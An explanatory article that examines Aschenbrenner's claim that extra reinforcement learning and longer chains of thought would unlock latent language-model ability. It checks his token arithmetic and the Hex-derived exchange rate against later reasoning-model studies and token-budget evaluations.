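# The test-time compute overhang: Aschenbrenner's argument that longer thinking would unlock latent AI ability

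## What Aschenbrenner claimed and how he reached his numbers

The test-time compute overhang is a hypothesis about large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner proposed it in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, already had most of the ability it needed for long and difficult work, but could not sustain a line of thought long enough to use it. If a modest amount of extra training fixed that, the same model could work on a problem for the equivalent of months instead of minutes, and its capabilities would jump without a bigger model.

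Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, runs Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund with the same name as his essay. The fund managed more than $10 billion in November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so an outsider can redo nearly all of its arithmetic.

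### Tokens, compute and orders of magnitude

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units roughly the size of a short word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, and each token requires more computation. Training compute is the computation developers use once, to build the model. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation the model uses each time it works on a task, and it grows with the number of tokens. A model that writes out its intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering therefore uses more test-time compute than one that answers immediately.

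The quantities range so widely that researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of 10, two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so a tenfold gain on top of a hundredfold gain is 3 OOMs.

Aschenbrenner makes the overhang argument in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter attributes AI progress to three drivers. The first is physical training compute, which had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The second is better algorithms, which had cut the computation needed for a given result by about another 0.5 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner calls the sum of these two "effective compute" and estimates that it rose by 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023.

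His third driver is "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model apply ability it already has. The clearest example is chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem step by step. Until about 2022, people had language models answer maths problems immediately, and a person would also do badly on hard problems that way. Aschenbrenner estimates that chain of thought was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on reasoning problems. He also cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks in which a model has to act on its own. The same underlying GPT-4 model went from 5% success to 20% with the additional training it had received by its release, and then to nearly 40% with further training, tools and supporting software. These precedents strongly support his case because they show that changes needing few resources can release ability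 a model already has. He concedes, though, that unhobbling is the hardest of the three drivers to quantify and that its gains are hard to put on the same scale as compute, which is the scale he uses for his estimate of the overhang.

AI forecasters used the word "overhang" before Aschenbrenner did. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems exist before anyone has written the software. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use several definitions, and advises people to avoid the term or define it each time. Most uses describe an unused resource that could quickly come into use once one obstacle is removed. In Aschenbrenner's version, the resource is the model's own ability, and the obstacle is that the model lacks the skill to think coherently at length.

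### The argument, premise by premise

The chapter makes its case in a few fast paragraphs. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. Most useful intellectual work takes hours, days, weeks or months. A scientist who could think about a problem for only five minutes would make no breakthroughs.
2. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently in a chain of thought, the equivalent of a few minutes. Newer models could read very long texts, but when they had to write at length they got stuck or went astray.
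3. Each of those tokens was already "quite smart".
4. The model lacked a few skills: making plans, noticing and correcting its own errors, and searching among possible solutions. A small amount of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, might teach them.
5. With those skills, a model could spend millions of tokens on one problem, as a person spends months on a project.
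6. A gain of many OOMs was therefore waiting behind a fairly small change in training.

Premise 4 leaves unexplained why a model with so much ability would not already have learned these skills. Aschenbrenner answers in a footnote that language models learn mainly from internet text, which contains almost no complete records of someone's thinking over a month of work. People publish the proof or the finished program and leave out the three weeks of wrong turns. On this account, GPT-4 failed at long tasks because of a gap in its training data, so the failure was weak evidence about its intelligence. This is a good explanation, but it shows only that the skill could have been missing for a reason unrelated to the model's intelligence. It does not show that the skill is easy to add, and Aschenbrenner says in the same footnote that adding it would take "a new kind of training".

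In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from the day the essay came out, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why anyone should expect this to be easy, given that few animals have slow, deliberate thought (psychologists' "System 2") and that evolution took a long time to produce it. Aschenbrenner replied that pre-training had already given language models rich internal representations of the world for RL to build on. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large amount of text. He contrasted this with robotics, where there is no such head start and RL has to teach everything. He said there might be only "a few extra tokens to learn", some that begin a plan and some that flag a mistake and send the model back over it.

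That reply gives a reason to think the training would take fewer resources than evolution did, but it does not include an estimate. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the change would not be trivial, that many details had to be right, and that it might take anywhere from six months to three years. Before the end of 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a language model trained to produce long and useful chains of thought.

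Aschenbrenner hedges in similar terms in Situational Awareness. He writes that unlocking test-time compute "might merely" take small algorithmic wins, and that "perhaps" a small amount of RL would be enough. At the end of the chapter, he warns that "the error bars are large" and that unhobbling may not go as far as hoped, which would leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. But he also writes that a simple change that released the overhang could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) even earlier than 2027, the date he considered plausible.

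### The token table

Aschenbrenner converts tokens into human working time to show how much thinking they represent. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The first three columns below are from his table, and the last works through one example per row.

| Tokens used on one problem | His human equivalent | Increase over GPT-4 | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
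| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (ChatGPT in mid-2024) | 300 tokens: 3 minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour | +1 OOM | 3,000 tokens: 30 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | +2 OOMs | 30,000 tokens: 5 hours |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | +3 OOMs | 300,000 tokens: 50 hours |
| Millions | Multiple months | +4 OOMs | 3,000,000 tokens: 12.5 weeks |

Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is correct. At 100 tokens a minute, an hour of thought is 6,000 tokens and a 40-hour week is 240,000. A million tokens is then about 167 hours, or just over four working weeks, so "multiple months" begins at around 2 million. Going from 300 tokens to 3 million is a factor of 10,000, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). But the categories are loose, and going from 900 tokens to 1 million, which also counts as "hundreds to millions", is only about 3 OOMs.

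The OOM column depends only on token counts, so the assumed speed of human thought doesn't affect it. If people think at 200 tokens a minute, every duration in the table halves but the +4 doesn't change. The durations illustrate what +4 OOMs might mean. Treating OOMs of tokens as OOMs of compute is a fair approximation, although each token takes somewhat more compute as the text before it gets longer.

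### The Hex experiment

To estimate how much more capable a model would become with ten thousand times more thinking, Aschenbrenner needed to convert test-time compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. He took the conversion rate from results on a board game.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombus-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules but strategic depth, and enlarging the board makes it harder. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game entirely by playing against itself, to train about 200 networks. Before each move, the program also runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Each position in the tree is a node, so the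 number of nodes measures the test-time compute used for a move.

The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks at different stages of training and played them against one another, with 1,024 games per pair. Jones used the results to give each snapshot an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, with perfect play set at zero. The main aim was to test whether results on small boards predict results on large ones, and they did.

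The exchange rate came from a small extra experiment that a colleague had suggested. During training, every network had searched 64 nodes per move. Jones now took snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board and let them search anywhere from 1 to 512 nodes. More search made them stronger, along an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Jones then plotted training compute against test-time compute for players of equal strength. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, down to the minimum of one node. A factor of 15 is log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.2 OOMs, so adding 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute improved play as much as adding 1 OOM of training compute.

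The result surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training. He reasoned that extra search has to improve play only in the current position, whereas extra training has to improve it across every position that might come up.

### From four OOMs to three

If 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute, then 4 OOMs can replace about 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2). Aschenbrenner rounds this down to +3 OOMs of pre-training compute, "if a similar relationship held in our case". He told Patel it was closer to 3.5. The difference between 3 and 3.5 OOMs is about a factor of three in compute, well within the uncertainty of the inputs.

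He then likens +3 OOMs to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so releasing the overhang would have been worth a whole generation of models. He estimates that physical training compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs between those two models. He credits algorithms with another 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, nearly all of which belongs to the later step because he regards GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. Together these estimates come to 2.5 to 4 OOMs, which is consistent with his comparison. The essay also loosely compares GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student.

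### Where the weight rests

The token table measures months of work by thinking time, but those months also include learning. A researcher three months into a project is better at the problem than on the first day, having run experiments, talked to colleagues and remembered what failed. Aschenbrenner lists the lack of long-term memory as a separate way in which models were hobbled, and treats getting to know a company and its work as another separate problem. A model that gained only the skill of thinking for longer would match his months-long worker less well than the table suggests.

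Aschenbrenner also assumes that the quality of each token holds up over a long run. He asks the reader to imagine "per-token" intelligence staying the same while the number of tokens grows ten-thousandfold. Suppose instead that in every 1,000 tokens a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake from which it never recovers. It would get through 1,000 tokens 99% of the time, 100,000 tokens 37% of the time, and a million tokens about 0.004% of the time. To have even odds of getting through a million, its rate of fatal mistakes would have to fall to about 0.07% per 1,000 tokens. Error correction matters so much to his case because a mistake that the model notices and repairs doesn't count toward that rate. In the interview with Patel, he describes two routes to models that can work alone for long stretches. Scaling makes each step more reliable, and unhobbling teaches the model to recover from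 mistakes, which the overhang argument assumes won't take long.

The borrowed exchange rate looks weakest where Hex differs from office work or research. A Hex program can list every legal move, work out the exact position each one produces, and determine with certainty who has won. Its search procedure is ordinary code that runs as correctly at 512 nodes as at 5. A language model planning a research project has none of these advantages. It has to learn how to search as well as what to look for, and often it has only its own evaluation to distinguish a good draft from a bad one. Jones noted that the smooth improvement in performance with compute might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules, and so might not extend even to other games. The largest training runs in the experiment also used only around 10¹⁷ operations, about eight OOMs fewer than the essay's estimate for GPT-4.

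Even if Hex were a perfect model of intellectual work, the experiment would not cover +4 OOMs. It ranged from 1 node to 512, or 2.7 OOMs, which at Jones's rate is equivalent to about 2.3 OOMs of training. Anything beyond that is extrapolation along a curve that flattens. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* argues more generally that training and inference compute can replace each other only within a limited span, often a few OOMs, with diminishing returns outside it.

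The exchange rate has held up better than its origins might suggest. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites Jones among others for the estimate that 1 OOM of inference often does as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training, which would make 4 OOMs of inference worth 2 to 4 of pre-training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best models in one band of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.2 OOMs and almost exactly the Hex figure. The close match is probably luck, because the comparison pools many different models and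 counts tokens, which usually take less compute in the smaller model.

Dividing 4 by either 1.2 or 1.4 still gives roughly 3, but this estimate holds only if the trade continues for the full 4 OOMs. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, however, scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period, and how much a model gained from each extra token depended heavily on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of two sibling models gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests models as customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more.

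## Checking whether the ability was already in the model

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, about three months after Aschenbrenner published his essay. It did far better on maths and science tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. OpenAI's announcement showed o1's score on AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rising with both training compute and test-time compute. But the compute axes had no numbers, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out, so outsiders couldn't tell how much extra training o1 had needed.

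Aschenbrenner deserves credit for describing this kind of model before anyone had released one, though less than the dates suggest. He worked at OpenAI until spring 2024, when the company was probably already developing o1. Outsiders had clues too, because Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve grade-school maths problems. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions, finds "real foresight" even after allowing for inside information, partly because the labs supposedly had not yet agreed on test-time compute when he wrote. The review gives no source for that claim. The safest reading is that he correctly described a technique his former employer was pursuing, which is weak evidence that he could predict the next technique. He was also too cautious about timing, having told Patel that the change might take six months to three years.

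To check whether Aschenbrenner's argument was sound, outsiders needed a reasoning model with a published training method. They got one in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

### How reinforcement learning lengthened the thinking

The cleanest test is R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1 that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe in Nature. They started from a base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training, and gave it RL without any human-written examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, gives the details of the loop:

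1. The model receives a maths, coding or logic problem whose answer a program can check, with an instruction to reason before answering.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts.
3. The program scores each attempt on whether the final answer is right and whether the reasoning sits between the required tags. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
4. The program subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation.
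5. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.
6. The loop repeats with 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Leaving aside the score for format, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves occasionally, so its success is some evidence of latent ability.

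Attempts in which the model checks its work or tries a second approach are more often right, so training reinforces those habits and the chains of thought grow, even though the scoring doesn't reward length. R1-Zero's use of words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" barely appeared early in training and became common only after step 8,000. These habits are close to the skills that Aschenbrenner said GPT-4 lacked.

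RL raised R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The base model's training data ran to July 2024, so it could have included the AIME problems. DeepSeek filtered out matching text but concedes that paraphrases could have remained. Memorisation probably doesn't explain much, though, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the training data ended.

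Simply making a model write more doesn't have this effect. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) forced models to continue by adding "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base as R1-Zero, then scored 30% on AIME 2024, up from 28.3%, and the models often just repeated themselves. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the obstacle was a missing skill.

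The gains were much smaller on work that resembles a job. On Codeforces programming contests, DeepSeek-V3 did better than 58.7% of human competitors and R1 did better than 96.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from software projects, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 scored 49.2%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the weaker engineering results to a shortage of RL data for such tasks. If that is right, skills learned on contest problems did not transfer very far by themselves, which matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because it is about long projects.

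### Did training release the ability or create it?

A large jump in scores could mean that RL released an existing ability or taught a new one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will nearly always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

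Researchers compared base models with versions of the same models trained further with reinforcement learning (RL). The models were mostly from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

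Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the base model's chains of thought for the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 problems from a grade-school set and 5 of 6 from AIME. Programming showed the same pattern, even though a guess almost never passes the tests there.

This strongly supports the premise that the ability was latent, at least in models of this size. It's also a problem for the rest of the overhang argument, because if RL only releases what the base model has, the base model limits how far longer thinking can go. But pass@k overstates how useful base models are, because it counts a problem as solved if even one of 128 answers is right, and someone working on an open research question has no answer key for finding that one. For practical purposes, a model that is usually right on the first attempt has an ability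 that the base model lacks.

Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's chains of thought, clearly did add ability. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. These gains don't count as an overhang in the smaller model, because the ability came from the stronger one.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) got similar gains without further training. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, and this method favours whole answers with a high probability. The model writes a draft, then rewrites everything after a random point. The method compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep, and repeats these steps. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths.

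| Method | MATH500 (competition maths) | HumanEval (short programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The method used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Low-temperature sampling, which just makes the model favour likelier tokens at each step, produced about two thirds of the RL gain on maths. Much of RL's effect on this model was therefore to make its choice of tokens less random.

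However, the RL-trained model's maths answers averaged 671 tokens, against 600 for the base model. The experiment shows that most of RL's benefit on short answers was already latent in the base model, but it can't show this for chains of thought that run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), a follow-up, tested an improved method on the same three small models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models. It reports that two recent base models, one with 120 billion parameters, can solve difficult problems without worked examples, although they rarely succeed on any single attempt.

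Other experiments suggest that RL can build new abilities out of old ones:

- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two existing ones, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, against 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems. Gains for three larger models ranged from 10 to 27 percentage points.
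- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL taught models to combine skills if they had first learned each skill separately. On the longest chains in its hardest test, this order of training led to a score of 30.4%, against 15.2% for models that had started with the combined task.

*Composition-RL* averaged over eight attempts, so it doesn't rule out that the untrained model would have solved the same problems given hundreds of attempts. Still, these results suggest that a strict division between releasing and creating ability is artificial. A long project is mostly a new combination of familiar steps. If a model can already do the steps and RL can teach it to combine them, a weaker version of Aschenbrenner's argument holds, in which the model had the parts of the ability but needed training to put them together.

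### Putting a number on unhobbling

Critics of Situational Awareness objected that unhobbling has no unit. Training compute is measured in operations, but a new ability such as planning can't be, so expressing it in orders of magnitude (OOMs) makes a guess look like a measurement. They also objected that the idea can't be falsified, because its defenders can explain any failure by saying that the model has the ability but is hobbled. The pass@k experiments partly address this second objection, because if the base model had never solved the problems, that would have been evidence against latent ability.

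Researchers can measure an improvement by how much more training compute the older method would have needed to reach the same score, a factor they call the compute-equivalent gain. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated it for early reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores in a family of models where both were known. It then found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the corresponding model without reasoning training. For o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9x. Across the benchmarks and model pairs, estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value near 10x. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute.

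A tenfold gain for less than 20% more compute is what we would expect from an overhang, but the estimate is rough. Epoch AI had few models to fit a curve to, and had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on. The method also counts gains from writing more tokens as gains from reasoning training, and leaves out other improvements in algorithms, which could bias the estimate downwards. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the test. With its largest thinking budget, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The gain from unhobbling can therefore be quantified, but only after the fact and for one test at a time, so this method can't confirm Aschenbrenner's estimate, which was a forecast about intellectual work in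 general.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, its long reasoning mode, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. Epoch AI treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and attributed about half of the gain over 3.5 to the training and half to the extra thinking. But even without extended thinking, 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so some of the half attributed to training came from longer answers.

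Ord corrected for this with the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He drew a line through 3.7's scores at different token counts and extended it down to the number of tokens that 3.5 used. The gap between that point on the line and 3.5's actual score is the improvement from training at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement came from longer chains of thought, which were up to 30 times as long on MATH level 5.

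| Benchmark | Points from training at fixed length | Points from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice for AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

RL did more than this table might suggest, because the points in the third column also depend on training. Wu's experiment shows that models without the right training waste the extra tokens. On these tests, RL mainly made long thinking worthwhile, which is the role Aschenbrenner gave it. The exact split is less certain, because it relies on one pair of models and on a linear trend that can't hold as scores approach 0% or 100%.

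The same models allow a rough check of the Hex exchange rate (1.2 OOMs of test-time compute for 1 OOM of training compute). Extended thinking multiplied 3.7's output by another 10 to 20, so 3.7 with extended thinking used roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as 3.5, or 1.3 to 1.8 OOMs more. Dividing by 1.2 gives a predicted gain of 1.1 to 1.5 OOMs of training compute, or 12x to 30x. The central estimate was 10x, slightly below that range.

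That is a respectable match for a number taken from a board game, although an estimate ranging from 1x to 100x is easy to match. The fit is worse under a stricter check. If half of a 10x gain came from extended thinking, that half is worth about 3x (because 3 × 3 ≈ 10), whereas the Hex rate predicts 7x to 12x for 10 to 20 times the tokens. The language models probably gained somewhat less from thinking longer than Hex players did. Both checks also cover less than two of the four OOMs in Aschenbrenner's argument. The later OOMs, which take a model from days of work to months, would have made the jump so large.

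### Whether the training stayed cheap

Reasoning training was cheap for the first models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 itself brought the total to 147,000, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. Training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on the same chips, according to DeepSeek's technical report, so the reasoning training added roughly 5%. The total leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, but "a small amount of RL" was a fair description.

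The compute used for RL was small at first but grew quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for that of o1, which came out only months earlier. Epoch AI noted that at this pace RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow to that of training compute overall. Two months later, xAI said that it had run RL for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale".

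Ord explains that RL compute could grow so fast at first because it was a tiny part of the total, so a company could increase it 10 or even 100 times before the whole training bill doubled. If RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute, for example, a hundredfold increase brings it level with pre-training, and the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Developers could therefore get the cheap gains that Aschenbrenner predicted only once, while RL was still a small share of training compute. Where RL has reached the scale of pre-training, further gains from it depend on buying more compute or finding better algorithms, both of which Aschenbrenner had already counted separately from the overhang.

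## Measuring what millions of tokens buy

The first reasoning models typically used tens of thousands of thinking tokens or fewer, so their gains are weak evidence about the effect of the millions in Aschenbrenner's argument. Researchers could test that range once developers had built capable agents, in which a language model repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. An agent can continue until it reaches its token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt at a task.

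To measure how much a larger token budget helps, researchers give a model far more tokens than usual, record how many it uses before first solving each task, and plot the share of tasks solved against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the model would probably solve more with a larger one. If the curve has flattened, extra tokens no longer help, at least with those tools and instructions. Most tests report only one point on this curve, so a failure may just mean the model ran out of tokens.

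### Budgets of up to 100 million tokens

The most direct test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They used seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt and five attempts at each task. Two simple techniques helped the models use such large budgets:

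- When the text in front of a model passed 130,000 tokens, it wrote a summary of its earlier work and continued from that.
- A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right. In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

The table shows how much the average score on those five benchmarks rose between the largest budget testers usually allow and the largest budget in the study. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the starting budgets differed widely between benchmarks.

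| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
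| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores seem to have barely risen, but the token budget grew by only about a third, and all six models tested were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and the next 600-fold increase added a third of a point. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

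The other two benchmarks tested hacking. One was a set of 71 shorter tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that models solved about 8% of them, or about six, only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The longer test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

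Newer models gained more from large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most later ones kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, while reductions in token use were less consistent. This fits the overhang argument poorly in one respect, because Aschenbrenner expected a fairly small change in training to unlock long thinking, but models kept getting better at using large budgets for at least a year and a half after o1.

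These scores are also generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. The pass@k measure has the same weakness. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't. Someone using a model for open-ended research usually can't give it that feedback. But the study used the same plain setup for every benchmark, and a setup designed for one kind of task might achieve more with the same number of tokens.

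### Logarithmic returns

On the benchmarks that respond to larger budgets, returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points:

score ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the number of points gained per doubling. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so FrontierMath's 11.7 points come to about 3.5 per doubling. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds about 3.5 points, and so does going from 5 million to 10 million, which takes five times as many extra tokens. The rule can hold over only part of the range, because no score can exceed 100%.

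AISI explains this pattern well. Longer tasks need more tokens, so each increase in the budget lets models solve another group of tasks. If a benchmark has as many tasks that take one to two hours as tasks that take two to four, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of solved tasks. The logarithmic curve therefore depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose, and it can make a large increase in ability look small.

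A measure based on the length of tasks avoids this problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating each model's success rate to those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

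On its hacking tasks, AISI estimates that the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of tokens. If that rate held across Aschenbrenner's four orders of magnitude (OOMs), the horizon would grow about 400-fold, from 5 minutes to 33 hours. That would be an enormous gain, though his table assumes the horizon would grow 10,000-fold. The measurement covers only 1.3 OOMs and only tasks where a program can confirm success.

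### An hour of work costs millions of tokens

Aschenbrenner's table equates an hour of human thought with 6,000 tokens. AISI finds that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. If an hour-long task uses 5 million tokens, the table's figure is too low by a factor of more than 800, and a million tokens, which the table treats as about a month of thought, would not be enough for an afternoon's work.

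Much of the difference comes from what each side counts. Aschenbrenner counted the tokens of a train of thought. The budgets in AISI's experiments also include the text a model reads, and an agent rereads the record of its work at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the record grows to 100,000 tokens. But the agent reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, or about 5 million in all. The new text is only 2% of that total and about 17 times the essay's 6,000 tokens, and some of it is program output rather than thought. The table is still too low, but by much less than it appears from the headline figures.

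AISI describes the link between human time and tokens as a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)ᵇ

The estimate puts the exponent b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if b = 1, and about five times as many if b = 0.7. The estimate covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and uses the successful attempt that took the fewest tokens on each. Longer tasks therefore seem to need more tokens because they involve more work, not just because agents waste more on them. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

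AISI's round numbers are hard to reconcile with this exponent. If an hour-long task takes 5 million tokens, the power law gives 66 million to 200 million for a 40-hour week, well short of billions. The Last Ones also suggests a lower figure, because models needed at least 30 million tokens for work that takes a person about 20 hours. The round numbers would fit if the exponent described human time as a power of tokens instead. Until AISI publishes its full analysis, which it lists as forthcoming, a reasonable range for a week's work is about 60 million to a few billion tokens.

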